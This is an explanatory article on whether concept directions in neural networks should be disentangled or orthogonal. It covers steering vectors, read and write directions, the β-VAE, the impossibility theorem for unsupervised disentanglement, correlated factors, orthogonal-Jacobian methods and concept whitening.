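# Should concepts in neural networks be disentangled? The benefits and costs of forcing orthogonality

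## What it means for concepts to be disentangled, decorrelated or orthogonal

A neural network processes an input, such as an email or a photograph, in a series of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called the input's activations. A list of 4,000 activations defines a point in a 4,000-dimensional space, called the layer's activation space. Many recognisable concepts, such as "this photograph shows a beard" or "this sentence is in the past tense", correspond at least roughly to directions in that space. Inputs that express a concept lie further along its direction than inputs that lack it.

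The directions for different concepts often overlap. In a language model, the direction for "formal" may partly align with the direction for "polite", so measuring formality also picks up some politeness. Some researchers treat this overlap as a defect, and either train networks to keep concepts separate or adjust the directions after training. They usually call the separated concepts "disentangled", though the word has been used for several different mathematical properties. Other researchers suspect that much of the overlap reflects real similarities between concepts. Formal and polite writing have something in common, and a network that made their directions orthogonal would have to represent the common part elsewhere or lose it.

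### Directions, cosines and steering

The simplest way to find how a language model represents the formality of emails is to average its activations over formal emails and over informal ones, then subtract the informal average from the formal average. The difference is a concept direction. To measure the formality of a new email, one projects its activations h onto this direction. *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) gives the concept activation as u · (h − h0), where u is the concept direction scaled to length one and h0 is a baseline. A strongly negative value means the email is informal. Formal and informal are opposite ends of a single axis, so they are not orthogonal.

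The cosine similarity of two directions u and v is u · v divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a multiple of a direction to its activations. For example, adding a multiple of the formality vector while the model writes a reply makes the reply more formal. Spillover is an accompanying change in another concept, such as the reply also becoming more polite.

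All of this depends on the linear representation hypothesis. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage and colleagues, 2022) popularized its basic form, that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. An earlier example of the idea comes from word embeddings, which assign a vector to each word. "King" minus "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman", so roughly the same vector leads from each male word to its female counterpart. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version, in which all features are directions, from a weak one, in which some are. The strong version has known counterexamples. For instance, some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction captures. The weak version is well supported but hard to refute. Whether a concept appears linear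 also depends on how the researcher defines it. In a network trained on the board game Othello, linear classifiers reached only 62–75% accuracy when distinguishing black pieces from white, but 99% when distinguishing the current player's pieces from the opponent's.

*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) points out that the hypothesis does not require different concepts to have orthogonal directions. The directions cannot all be orthogonal in a layer with fewer dimensions than concepts.

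### Four properties that often go by one name

Whether two directions are **orthogonal** depends only on the directions and the inner product, the rule for multiplying two vectors that defines lengths and angles, so once these are known, one can check it without any data. Most people use the ordinary dot product without comment. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) shows that this choice is sometimes arbitrary. A transformer, the standard architecture for language models, compares "query" and "key" vectors to determine how much each word draws on the others. One can stretch and skew all the queries and apply the compensating transformation to the keys. This changes the angles between the queries but leaves the network's outputs exactly the same, so those angles depend on how the network is written down as well as on what it computes.

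**Decorrelated activations.** Whether two concepts' activations are correlated depends on the dataset. Suppose a model has orthogonal directions for formality and politeness. If it runs on a company archive in which most formal emails are also polite, the two activations will correlate. If it runs on emails chosen so that half of the formal ones and half of the informal ones are polite, the correlation disappears, even though the directions are the same. People confuse orthogonality with decorrelation partly because signal processing also uses the word "orthogonal" for random variables. The lecture slides *Orthogonal Functions and Transforms* define two variables as orthogonal if their product averages zero, which is the same as being uncorrelated when either has mean zero. Orthogonal directions also give uncorrelated projections if the activations are first whitened, meaning linearly transformed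 to have zero mean, unit variance and no correlation between coordinates.

**Statistically independent activations** meet a stronger condition than uncorrelated ones, because knowing the value of one doesn't change the distribution of the other. For example, one activation might score reviews as −1, 0 or 1 for negative, neutral or positive, with each equally common, while a second scores them as 1 if they express a strong feeling of either kind and 0 if they are neutral. The first score and the product of the two scores both average zero, so the correlation is zero. But the scores are not independent, because the first determines the second.

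Concepts can be called disentangled if intervening to change one leaves the others unchanged. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) formalizes this as causal selectivity, which means that adding any multiple of one concept's direction does not change the model's probabilities for the other attributes. Concepts can meet this condition even if they are correlated in the data. *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support* (Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of cows, which mostly stand on grass, and camels, which mostly stand on sand. A cow on sand is unlikely but possible. Its definition of disentanglement therefore requires only that every combination of values be possible, however rare, rather than that the factors be independent.

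Disentanglement has no agreed definition, according to *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2024). One common definition requires that changing one coordinate of the representation changes one factor in the world. Another requires that changing one factor changes only one coordinate. Both usually assume that the factors are independent, which causes problems when they are not. For example, suppose a coordinate encodes only the shape of a fruit. If the shape is that of a banana, the colour is probably yellow, so even this ideal coordinate carries information about colour and would score worse on a test for independence.

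*Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) shows that even with full supervision, no method can encode correlated factors into independent subspaces, and that training for independence anyway hurts performance. Both this paper and Almudévar and Ortega propose conditional independence instead, which means that once the true shape is known, the shape coordinate should give no further information about colour.

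*A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater, 2026) defines disentanglement for subspaces, in which a concept may occupy several dimensions. A concept's subspace is disentangled from another concept if a classifier cannot predict the other concept from that subspace, but can still predict it from what remains after the subspace is erased. The relation need not be mutual. In the language model BERT's representations of short biographies, the one-dimensional gender subspace contained almost no information about profession, but the subspace for the 28 professions still revealed gender.

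### Why separate concepts, and why hesitate

Reading a concept cleanly, editing it precisely and combining it freely with others all seem to require directions that do not overlap. *ConceptBasis* (Zhou and Gerych, 2026) points out that if the directions for "red", "round" and "apple" share components, a high score for redness may partly reflect appleness. An edit meant to remove the red will also remove some of the appleness, and adding the three vectors to search for an image of a red, round apple counts the shared component repeatedly.

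*Representation Learning* (2012), a review by Yoshua Bengio, Aaron Courville and Pascal Vincent, observed that the factors behind an image, such as the light source, the shapes and the materials, tend to change independently of each other. The broader hope was that a representation that separated these factors would be more robust.

That premise suits light and shape better than it suits "fuzzy", "furry" and "hairy". Zhou and Gerych merge such synonyms before training, because their orthogonality objective would otherwise push apart directions that describe the same property. They merge a group of words only if every pair's patterns of use across object classes correlate at 0.5 or more. "Soft" meets this threshold with "fluffy" but not with "furry", so it stays a separate concept, which training then pushes away from its neighbours. The cut-off is sensible, but similarity in meaning is a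 matter of degree. Entailment is a harder problem, because every tiger is an animal. "Tiger without animal" is therefore impossible, not just rare like a cow on sand, and it is unclear what changing the two in isolation would mean.

### One cosine, two explanations

A small example shows how much a measured overlap can leave open. Let the activations of an email be

h = c1 e1 + c2 e2,

where c1 is 1 for a formal email and 0 otherwise, c2 is the same for a polite one, and e1 and e2 are orthogonal vectors of length one. The model thus keeps the concepts perfectly apart. Half the emails are formal and half are polite, but of the formal ones 80% are polite, and of the informal ones only 20%.

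Now estimate the formality direction by the difference of group means. The formal group averages e1 + 0.8 e2 and the informal group averages 0.2 e2, so the difference is

e1 + 0.6 e2.

The 0.6 comes entirely from the choice of emails. By symmetry, the estimate for politeness is 0.6 e1 + e2. The dot product of the two estimates is 1.2 and each has squared length 1.36, so their cosine is 1.2/1.36, or about 0.88. The estimates are therefore about 28 degrees apart, even though the true directions are orthogonal. Steering with the estimated formality vector would add 0.6 units of politeness for each unit of formality.

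Orthogonalising helps here if it is done symmetrically. Symmetric orthogonalisation scales both vectors to length one, then replaces them with the closest perpendicular pair, which turns each by the same angle away from the other. Each estimate had tilted 31 degrees towards the other, so this turns each back by 31 degrees and recovers e1 and e2 exactly. The better-known Gram–Schmidt procedure keeps the first vector fixed and moves only the second, which would leave both 31 degrees off. The symmetric method is exact here only because both estimates tilted by the same amount. If formal emails had been rarer than polite ones, the tilts would have differed, and each corrected vector would have been off by half the difference.

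Now change the story and keep the cosine. This time the emails are balanced, so that formality and politeness are statistically independent, but the model itself stores them along overlapping directions:

h = c1 d1 + c2 d2,

with d1 and d2 of length one and cosine 15/17. Because the labels are independent, politeness averages out of the formality comparison, and the difference of group means is d1 exactly. The two estimates are correct, and their cosine is 0.88, the same as before.

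Symmetric orthogonalisation cannot distinguish the two situations, so it again turns each vector by 31 degrees, this time away from its true direction. An email that is formal but not polite scores 1 along d1 and 0.86 along u1, the new formality vector. An email that is polite but not formal should score 0 on formality, but it scores 0.88 along d1 and 0.51 along u1. The change reduces cross-talk without removing it, and it makes steering worse. Adding d1 to the activations raises c1 by one and leaves c2 alone, so d1 passes the isolation test. Adding u1 fails the test because u1 = 1.82 d1 − 1.09 d2, which means it raises c1 by 1.82 and lowers c2 by 1.09.

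### Reading and writing with different vectors

In the second story, d1 is the right vector for changing formality and a poor one for measuring it. Nothing obliges anyone to use one vector for both jobs. Keep d1 and d2 as write directions, the vectors by which the concepts enter the activations, and look for a read direction r1 with r1 · d1 = 1 and r1 · d2 = 0. With ρ for the cosine, the solution in the plane of the two vectors is

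r1 = (d1 − ρ d2) / (1 − ρ²),

and r2 follows by swapping the labels. The pair r1, r2 is the dual basis of d1, d2. Since r1 · h = c1 and r2 · h = c2 for every email, both concepts now read perfectly, and the write directions have not moved.

Canceling politeness makes the reading along r1 more sensitive to noise. If every direction of activation space has random noise of variance σ², a reading along a vector r has noise of variance σ² times the squared length of r. The squared length of r1 is 1/(1 − ρ²) = 289/64, about 4.5, compared with 1 for a unit vector. The vector r1 is this long because it uses only the small part of d1 that is orthogonal to d2, and amplifying that part also amplifies its noise. The factor would be only 1.33 at a cosine of 0.5, and about 50 at 0.99.

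Neuroscientists encountered this distinction earlier. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) imagine two recording channels, one that picks up a brain signal plus the heartbeat and one that picks up only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal, so the read direction is (1, −1), with equally large weights on both channels. The signal itself appears only in the first channel, so its write direction is (1, 0). A surgeon who treated the read weights as a map of the signal could cut in the wrong place. Read weights have to both amplify the signal and cancel everything else, and one cannot tell from a single weight which of the two it does.

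*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) splits the linear representation hypothesis into two parts. Linear representation means that the activations are a sum of write vectors, one per feature, each scaled by its feature's value. Linear accessibility means that a dot product with some read vector recovers each feature to within a small error. Accurate reading requires each feature's read vector to be nearly orthogonal to the *other* features' write vectors, but the write vectors need not be orthogonal to one another. In an extreme construction from the paper, all the write vectors point in almost the same direction, as do all the read vectors, and each feature's read vector is nearly perpendicular to its own write vector, yet every feature is still readable. This construction needs long vectors. If all the vectors must have length close to 1 and the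 permitted error is close to zero, each feature's read and write vectors must point in nearly the same direction, and different features must be nearly orthogonal. Long read vectors also amplify noise in the activations, so a network that has to keep them short needs its features to be nearly orthogonal.

A published cosine may compare read directions or write directions, depending on how the researchers estimated them. The usual concept activation vector is the weight vector of a linear classifier trained on examples with and without the concept. Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025) note in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* that this vector approximates a read direction, while a difference of group means estimates a write direction. In the second story, the write directions have a cosine of +0.88 and the dual read directions have a cosine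 of −0.88, so two careful researchers could report opposite signs for the same model and the same emails.

Dual read directions don't always work either. They subtract a politeness component that the model never mixed in when they are applied to the biased estimates from the first story. The table shows the formality score each method gives to an email that is formal but not polite, and to one that is polite but not formal. The correct scores are 1 and 0, respectively.

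| Vector used to read formality | Orthogonal directions, correlated labels: formal only | Orthogonal directions, correlated labels: polite only | Overlapping directions, independent labels: formal only | Overlapping directions, independent labels: polite only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of group means, scaled to length 1 | 0.86 | 0.51 | 1 | 0.88 |
| The same after symmetric orthogonalisation | 1 | 0 | 0.86 | 0.51 |
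| Dual read direction | 1.82 | −1.09 | 1 | 0 |

Each correction is exact in one situation and wrong in the other, but both situations have the same cosine, so the cosine alone cannot show whether an overlap is an error. Here, regressing the activations on both labels at once can distinguish the two situations. The regression estimates each concept's partial effect, which is the change in activations associated with that concept when the other is held fixed. These partial effects are orthogonal in the first situation and 28 degrees apart in the second. Zhou and Gerych estimate directions for image embeddings this way, though the regression controls only for labelled concepts. Any remaining overlap may reflect shared meaning, too few dimensions or an unlabelled third concept. Distinguishing these explanations requires evidence of how the network behaves when someone moves the directions.

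## Independent factors in image generators: the β-VAE and its successors

Much of the early work on disentanglement used image generators, because it is easy to list the factors behind a simple picture, such as the lighting and an object's position, size and colour. The review by Bengio, Courville and Vincent had made separating such factors a goal. Later researchers drew on it for a working definition: each unit of a disentangled representation responds to one factor and hardly changes with the others. Most early methods needed labels, or at least the number of factors. In *β-VAE*, Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017) tried to find the factors from unlabelled images alone.

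### The β-VAE

The β-VAE modifies the variational autoencoder (VAE), which consists of two networks joined by a short list of numbers. The encoder takes an image x and outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each of, say, ten latent coordinates. The VAE draws a value for each coordinate from the normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation, and the decoder reconstructs the image from these ten values, written z. After training, the decoder alone can generate new images from ten values drawn from a standard normal distribution.

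Training maximises

E[log p(x|z)] − β · KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. In the second, q(z|x) is the encoder's distribution for the image, and p(z) is the prior, a standard normal distribution with independent coordinates. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far q departs from p. Setting β to 1 gives the ordinary VAE. Higgins and colleagues derived the formula from the problem of reconstructing as well as possible while keeping the divergence below a fixed limit. β is the multiplier that enforces the limit.

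For one coordinate, the divergence is ½(μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1). It is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1, and a coordinate with those values for every image carries no information about them. Shrinking σ to 0.1 makes the coordinate more precise but raises the divergence to 1.8, even if μ stays at 0. With β = 4, the penalty in the loss is 7.2. A coordinate stays informative after training only if it improves the reconstruction term by more than its penalty.

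A larger β should help separate the factors because it penalizes dependence between the latent coordinates. Averaged over all images, the KL term splits into two parts. One is the mutual information between the images and their latent values. The other is the divergence between the prior and the overall distribution of latent values, which grows when the coordinates depend on one another. Raising β penalizes both parts, so the latent values also carry less information about the images, and the reconstructions blur. Two successors, FactorVAE and β-TCVAE, put the extra penalty on the dependence between coordinates, known as the total correlation.

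To measure disentanglement, Higgins and colleagues generated 737,280 small black-and-white images of hearts, ovals and squares, now called dSprites, covering every combination of shape, position, size and rotation. Their test takes pairs of images that share one factor, such as size, and differ at random in the rest. It averages the differences between their latent means, and a linear classifier tries to identify the shared factor from these averages. An ordinary VAE scored 61.6% and a β-VAE with β = 4 scored 99.2%, about the same as DC-IGN, a method that had partial labels. On photographs of faces, the ordinary VAE mixed the angle of the head with emotion and gender, while a β-VAE with β = 250 gave the angle its own coordinate. A β-VAE trained on chairs could draw an armchair with a round office-chair base, a combination that did not occur in the data.

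As β increased, disentanglement first rose and then fell. It fell because a model with too little capacity for all the factors has to combine several of them in one coordinate. At high β, models also dropped factors that change only a few pixels. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018) therefore treats β as a limit on the capacity of the latent bottleneck.

The axes of the latent space are at right angles for every value of β. Changing β changes which properties of the image each axis encodes, and independence alone does not determine which properties those are. Higgins and colleagues pointed out that principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA) also aim for uncorrelated or independent coordinates, but that these generally do not line up with the factors. On their test, PCA scored 84.9% and ICA scored 42.0%.

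### A rotation that the images cannot reveal

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, turned this gap into a theorem. Take a generator with two latent coordinates, z1 for an object's size and z2 for its brightness, both drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. This generator is perfectly disentangled. Now define two new coordinates by turning the axes 45 degrees:

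a = (z1 + z2)/√2 and b = (z1 − z2)/√2.

A two-dimensional standard normal distribution is the same in every direction, so a and b are also independent standard normal variables. A second generator can take a and b, convert them back into z1 and z2, and pass these to the first generator. It produces the same images with the same frequencies. But raising a makes the object larger and brighter, and raising b makes it larger and darker, so each coordinate changes both factors. A method that uses only the images therefore has no basis for choosing the first generator over the second.

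The proof extends this to any independent factors with a probability density, including ones whose distribution does change when rotated:

1. Replace each factor's value by its percentile. The factors are now independent and uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Convert each percentile to the corresponding value of a standard normal variable.
3. Rotate (or reflect) the result with an orthogonal matrix that has no zero entries, so that every new coordinate depends on every old one.
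4. Undo the second step and then the first, one coordinate at a time.

The resulting coordinates have the same joint distribution as the original factors, but each depends on all of them. Infinitely many matrices work in the third step, so infinitely many entangled generators fit the data as well as the disentangled one. Labels or a restriction on the kinds of generator allowed would distinguish the disentangled generator from the others. The theorem therefore does not rule out that particular methods could work on particular images because of some helpful bias in the network or the data.

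To find out, the same team trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets, using six VAE-based methods, each with six regularisation strengths and 50 random seeds. On average, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and strength together explained 59%, and the rest was due to the random seed. A run with a poor setting and a lucky seed often beat one with a good setting and an unlucky seed. The researchers could not identify the lucky runs without labels, because neither the reconstruction error nor any other unsupervised score they tried tracked disentanglement reliably. When they chose settings on one dataset and applied them to another, using the same metric for both, the resulting model at least matched a randomly chosen one in only 59.3% of trials.

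Stronger regularisation generally made the *sampled* latent values less dependent on one another, as intended. But the encoder's *means*, which most people use as the representation, generally became more dependent. The exception was DIP-VAE-I, which penalises the covariance of the means themselves. The noise added in sampling accounts for at least part of the difference between samples and means. Suppose the means of two coordinates each have variance 0.1 across images and a covariance of 0.09, so that their correlation is 0.9. If the encoder adds independent noise of variance 0.9 to each, the covariance stays at 0.09 but the variances rise to 1, so the correlation of the samples is only 0.09. Noise can therefore satisfy the penalty while the means remain almost collinear.

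Higher disentanglement scores also did not reliably make later learning easier, which was the promised practical benefit. If they had, a classifier trained on the representations of 100 examples would have consistently come closer to the accuracy it would reach with 10,000. Locatello and colleagues warned against reading too much into this result, because few of their models were well disentangled and they did not test interpretability or fairness.

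### When the factors occur together

The factors in all seven datasets varied independently, which is seldom true of factors in real photographs. For example, people with long feet tend to be tall. In *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020) trained 4,260 models to study what methods that assume independence learn when factors are correlated.

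Träuble and colleagues went a step beyond the impossibility theorem by proving that if the prior is independent and the true factors are not, a generator can match the data perfectly only if it is entangled (given a smooth, invertible map between factors and coordinates). For example, a disentangled generator that drew foot length and height independently would often produce tall people with tiny feet. Such people are rare in the data, so the generator would fit worse. An entangled generator can therefore have a higher likelihood than a disentangled one when the factors are correlated, whereas a disentangled generator and its rotations have the same likelihood when the factors are independent.

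In the simplest case, height and foot length are jointly normal, each scaled to variance 1, with correlation ρ. The favoured coordinates are then their sum and difference, each divided by √2, which are independent and have variances 1 + ρ and 1 − ρ. The sum measures overall size and the difference measures how large the feet are for the person's height, so neither coordinate is height itself, though both describe a body well.

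Träuble and colleagues found this pattern in experiments on datasets with known factors, which they sampled so that the values of two factors fell near a straight line. The spread around the line, σ, is measured as a fraction of the factors' range. For most settings they trained 180 models, using the same six methods as Locatello and colleagues. In Shapes3D, a set of computer-drawn scenes each containing one object, they correlated the object's size with the viewing angle. When the correlation was strong, the models typically used one coordinate for movement along the line and another for movement across it. The table gives an entanglement score for the correlated pair, with the median for the other pairs in brackets. A higher score means the two factors are harder to separate in the latent code.

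| Dataset and correlated pair | Strong (σ = 0.2) | Medium (σ = 0.4) | Weak (σ = 0.7) | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D: object size and viewing angle | 0.38 (0.09) | 0.26 (0.09) | 0.13 (0.09) | 0.08 (0.08) |
| dSprites: orientation and horizontal position | 0.17 (0.13) | 0.16 (0.13) | 0.14 (0.13) | 0.11 (0.13) |
| MPI3D: two movements of a robot arm | 0.20 (0.16) | 0.19 (0.16) | 0.17 (0.15) | 0.16 (0.15) |

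The effect is large in Shapes3D and small in the other two datasets, where the methods did not separate even the uncorrelated pairs especially well. Disentanglement scores averaged over all factors may not show the effect, because one entangled pair barely changes the average.

Two remedies worked. The first, applied after training, finds the two entangled coordinates, fits a linear regression that predicts the two true factors from them, and replaces the coordinates with the predictions. The score for the strongly correlated Shapes3D pair fell from 0.38 to 0.17 with 100 labelled images, and to 0.15 with 10,000. The linear version fails if the correlation has spread over more than two coordinates, or if a factor such as colour has no natural order.

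The second remedy is to train the model on pairs of images that differ in just one factor, as neighbouring video frames might, without telling it which factor changed. Training forces the coordinates that seem unchanged to take the same values for both images. This often gave perfect disentanglement at every strength of correlation, even though the factors were correlated in the pairs too. Apparently, the model can learn to separate height from foot length by seeing height change even slightly while foot length stays the same.

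Roth and colleagues looked for a remedy that needs neither labels nor pairs. Their criterion, that every combination of factor values be possible, also provides a way to detect a rotation, because the data fill a box only in the disentangled coordinates. Suppose height and foot length each lie within a fixed range, and every combination of the two sometimes occurs. A plot of one against the other then fills a square. In the rotated coordinates, overall size and relative foot size, the same people fill a diamond, because the very largest person cannot also have feet that are extremely large for their height.

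The training penalty checks this for two coordinates at a time. It takes a batch of encoded images and forms every recombination of the observed values, such as the first coordinate of one image with the second coordinate of another. It then measures the distance from each recombination to the nearest encoded image in the batch. The largest distance, called a Hausdorff distance, is the penalty for that pair of coordinates. Mapping every image to the same point would reduce the penalty to zero, so the model must also reconstruct the images.

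Adding this penalty raised the β-VAE's median DCI disentanglement score on Shapes3D from 70.7 to 91.2 out of 100 when the factors were uncorrelated, and from 38.0 to 63.5 when one factor was correlated with all the others. The score is high when each coordinate is useful for predicting only one factor. On harder data, a lot of entanglement remained. The score on dSprites with one correlated pair rose from 9.5 to 19.7. On the robot-arm images, the best version of the method set β to zero, which removed the pressure for independence.

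Scores still fell as correlations grew stronger, as one would expect, because the method needs rare combinations to appear occasionally. If nobody in a batch has long legs and tiny feet, the people in it form a narrow band, which looks like a box in the *rotated* coordinates. The criterion also does not handle concepts where one entails the other, such as "tiger" and "animal".

### Combinations missing from the training data

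Researchers wanted separate factors partly so that models could recombine them. A model trained on squares, and on other shapes on the right-hand side of the picture, should be able to draw a square on the right even if no training image showed one there. *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation* (Montero, Ludwig and colleagues, 2021) tested this by removing some combinations from dSprites and a set of 3D shapes, training VAEs, β-VAEs and FactorVAEs on the remaining images, and checking whether each model could reconstruct the removed ones.

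The tests differed in how much was missing from the training data. The easiest divided each of the five factors into three bins and removed one of the 243 resulting combinations, ellipses of a certain size and rotation in one corner. Every model passed, and the entangled ones tended to give better reconstructions. A harder test removed all squares from the right half of the picture but kept squares on the left and other shapes on the right. Every model failed. The entangled models tended to draw a blob in the correct place, and the more disentangled ones drew the most similar shape they had seen there.

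To test whether incomplete disentanglement explained the failure, Montero and colleagues removed the encoder and gave a decoder the true factor values, so that its input was perfectly disentangled. The decoder's numerical error was lower, but it still failed to draw the missing squares. A decoder can receive shape and position as separate inputs and still process them together. It can learn one routine for squares on the left and another for ellipses on the right without learning one for squares on the right.

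Träuble and colleagues had found that one of their entangled Shapes3D models correctly reconstructed objects whose combinations of size and viewing angle had never occurred in training. When they plotted its latent codes, the unseen combinations extended the grid formed by the seen ones. Size and angle both vary smoothly, which may make them easier to extrapolate than shape identity. This model generalised while entangled and Montero's decoder failed while disentangled, so disentanglement seems neither necessary nor sufficient for generalising to new combinations.

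Later tests have mostly supported Montero and colleagues. *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (2023) trained classifiers to recognise shape and size from disentangled representations. The classifiers did well on randomly chosen test images but often no better than guessing on unseen combinations. Montero, Bowers and Malhotra (2024), in *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation*, again describe disentangled models' ability to generalise in this way as extremely limited. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) still calls the relationship between disentanglement and such generalisation unclear, and says the hard cases are those where factors interact, meaning that one factor's effect on the image depends on the value of another.

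### Orthogonal effects in place of independent factors

If independence is false of most data and does not identify the factors even when it is true, perhaps it was the wrong thing to ask for. Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, define factors by their effects on the image. Write the generator as x = f(z). Moving the coordinate z_i very slightly changes all the pixels a little, and the list of these changes per unit of movement, ∂f/∂z_i, is a vector with one entry per pixel. These vectors are the columns of the generator's Jacobian matrix. The condition is that

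(∂f/∂z_i) · (∂f/∂z_j) = 0 for all i ≠ j, at every point z.

A slider for hair length and a slider for smiling have orthogonal columns in the decoder's Jacobian if they change different pixels. They can also change the same pixels, as long as the products of their changes at each pixel sum to zero. This condition doesn't restrict how often long hair and smiles occur together, so the factors can be correlated to any degree. The columns can also point in different directions at different points in the latent space.

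This condition can detect the rotation in Locatello's theorem. Suppose that a unit of size changes the image by a vector of length 3, and a unit of brightness changes it by a perpendicular vector of length 1. With axes along those two vectors, the columns after a 45-degree rotation are (3, 1)/√2 and (3, −1)/√2. They are no longer orthogonal, since their dot product is 4 and their cosine is 0.8. If both lengths had been 1, the rotated columns would still be orthogonal, and the condition would not detect the rotation.

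Orthogonality alone is therefore not enough, as Simon and colleagues show with the position of a ball on a field. One can describe it by its distances along the two sides, or by its distance and direction from a fixed point. Both systems have perpendicular coordinate lines everywhere. Something else has to decide between them, and the paper proves that either of two further assumptions will do:

- The factors are statistically independent, and at most one of them has a normal distribution. This rules out the rotation above, because independent variables that are not normal generally become dependent when rotated.
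- The factors may depend on each other, but each has a bounded range and every combination of values is possible. On a rectangular field this favours the distances along the sides, because the greatest distances from a fixed point occur only in the directions of corners.

The second assumption is essentially Roth's. In the paper's example, altitude and temperature satisfy it because someone can heat a room on a mountain. Under either assumption, the images determine the factors up to their order and each one's measurement scale.

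Simon and colleagues present this as a challenge to the view that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible. It does not contradict the theorem, which showed that some restriction on the generator was necessary, because their proof relies on a strong one. Besides orthogonality, the proof requires a smooth, invertible generator and excludes interactions that appear only when several factors change together. It also measures angles with the ordinary dot product over pixels. Smiling and opening one's mouth alter many of the same pixels, and it isn't clear why the two changes should be perpendicular just because people have separate words for them.

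The experiments support the mathematics on artificial data built to match its assumptions. The team trained 720 normalizing flows, invertible networks that turn simple noise into data, on datasets with three, six or nine factors. Unconstrained flows fitted the data well but did not recover the factors. Flows with a penalty for non-orthogonal columns often recovered them almost perfectly, and did about as well with dependent factors as with independent ones.

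A further experiment suggests that much of the β-VAE's success, which researchers had credited to independent coordinates, may have come from orthogonality. For any given image, a VAE's encoder adds noise to each latent coordinate independently. Independent noise is ideal only if the columns of the decoder's Jacobian are orthogonal, because otherwise an error in one coordinate could partly correct an error in another. Earlier theoretical work had established that training therefore pushes the columns towards orthogonality. Simon and colleagues replaced the independent noise with a flexible distribution, which removes this pressure but keeps the pressure for independent coordinates across the dataset. The average DCI disentanglement score fell from 0.53 to 0.18 on Shapes3D and from 0.19 to 0.10 on dSprites. The Shapes3D baseline varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.30 over ten seeds,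 but all five metrics fell on both datasets.

If so, the obvious next step is to impose orthogonality outright. Galperin and Köthe (2026), in *From Core to Detail*, advise against making it a strict requirement. They conjecture, without a proof, that a generator with exactly orthogonal columns and independent latent coordinates cannot represent every distribution of images. A strict constraint would then force the model to misrepresent some data. Their "entropy-ordered flows" instead add a penalty to the usual training loss:

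λ · (Σ log ‖J_i‖ − log |J|),

where ‖J_i‖ is the length of the i-th column and |J| is the volume of the box that the columns span. A box with edges of given lengths has the largest volume when they meet at right angles, so the penalty is zero for orthogonal columns and positive otherwise. For two columns 30 degrees apart, it is 0.69λ. Computing every column would be slow, so each training step uses one random column per image, which makes training about 2.5 times as slow as for an ordinary flow.

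On small photographs of faces, Galperin and Köthe varied λ from 0 to 10. At 0.01, the penalty removed most of the non-orthogonality with almost no loss of fit, but two training runs shared only about four features. The fit to unseen images was best at λ = 1, so orthogonality helped the model generalise up to that point. The number of shared features also peaked there, at 121, and rose to 154 with longer training. Runs of ordinary flows shared none, and runs of the best VAEs shared about 16, though the VAEs had only 32 coordinates, compared with the flow's 2,352. At λ = 10, both the fit and the quality of generated faces got worse. Strong penalties push the flow towards PCA, because a linear generator can always satisfy them exactly, whereas curved orthogonal coordinates are hard to find. Some of the damage at λ = 10 may also be due to noise from the random choice of columns.

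Features that recur from run to run are not necessarily the ones people have names for. On a score based on labelled facial attributes, λ = 0.1 did best, with 1.00, while λ = 1 scored 0.72, the same as FactorVAE. On dSprites, where the true factors are known, the flow with λ = 1 scored 0.07 on DCI, well below β-TCVAE's 0.25, but it led on Shapes3D, with 0.52 against 0.42. Faces also suit the method because they form a single connected family. Galperin and Köthe say it does not yet disentangle data in separate clusters, such as images of different digits, because a flow must stretch its smooth coordinate grid across the gaps between them.

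## Concept whitening: giving each concept its own axis in an image classifier

Labels can determine the right rotation of a latent space, which unlabelled images cannot do. In *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020) used labels to give concepts such as "bed" and "person" their own axes inside an image classifier. They consider a layer disentangled if images of a concept score high on that concept's axis and low on the others, and if images of different concepts have nearly orthogonal activations.

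### The module, step by step

Many image classifiers contain batch-normalisation layers, which rescale each channel of the activations to mean zero and variance one but leave the channels correlated. Concept whitening replaces one of these layers. It turns the activations h into

z = QᵀW(h − μ).

1. **Centring** subtracts the mean μ. Without this step, all the activations might lie far from the origin in the same direction. Any two of them would then have a cosine near 1, whatever the images showed.
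2. **Whitening** multiplies the result by a matrix W with WᵀW = Σ⁻¹, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. Every coordinate now has variance 1, and no two coordinates correlate.
3. **Rotation** multiplies by Qᵀ, where QᵀQ = I, so the columns of Q have length one and are mutually orthogonal. Whitened data stay white under any rotation, which leaves Q free to align the axes with concepts. Each labelled concept j gets a column q_j. Training chooses the columns to make the average of q_j · W(h − μ) over example images of concept j, summed over all the concepts, as large as possible.

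The concept examples can come from a separate dataset. Chen and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise types of scene in the Places365 photographs, and used objects cropped from MS COCO, a collection with 80 labelled kinds of object, as concept examples. Training alternates between the two datasets. The network learns to classify scenes for 20 batches while Q stays fixed. Then a step on the concept examples adjusts Q while everything else stays fixed. This update keeps Q's columns exactly orthogonal. A network that already classified scenes well needed only one more pass through the data.

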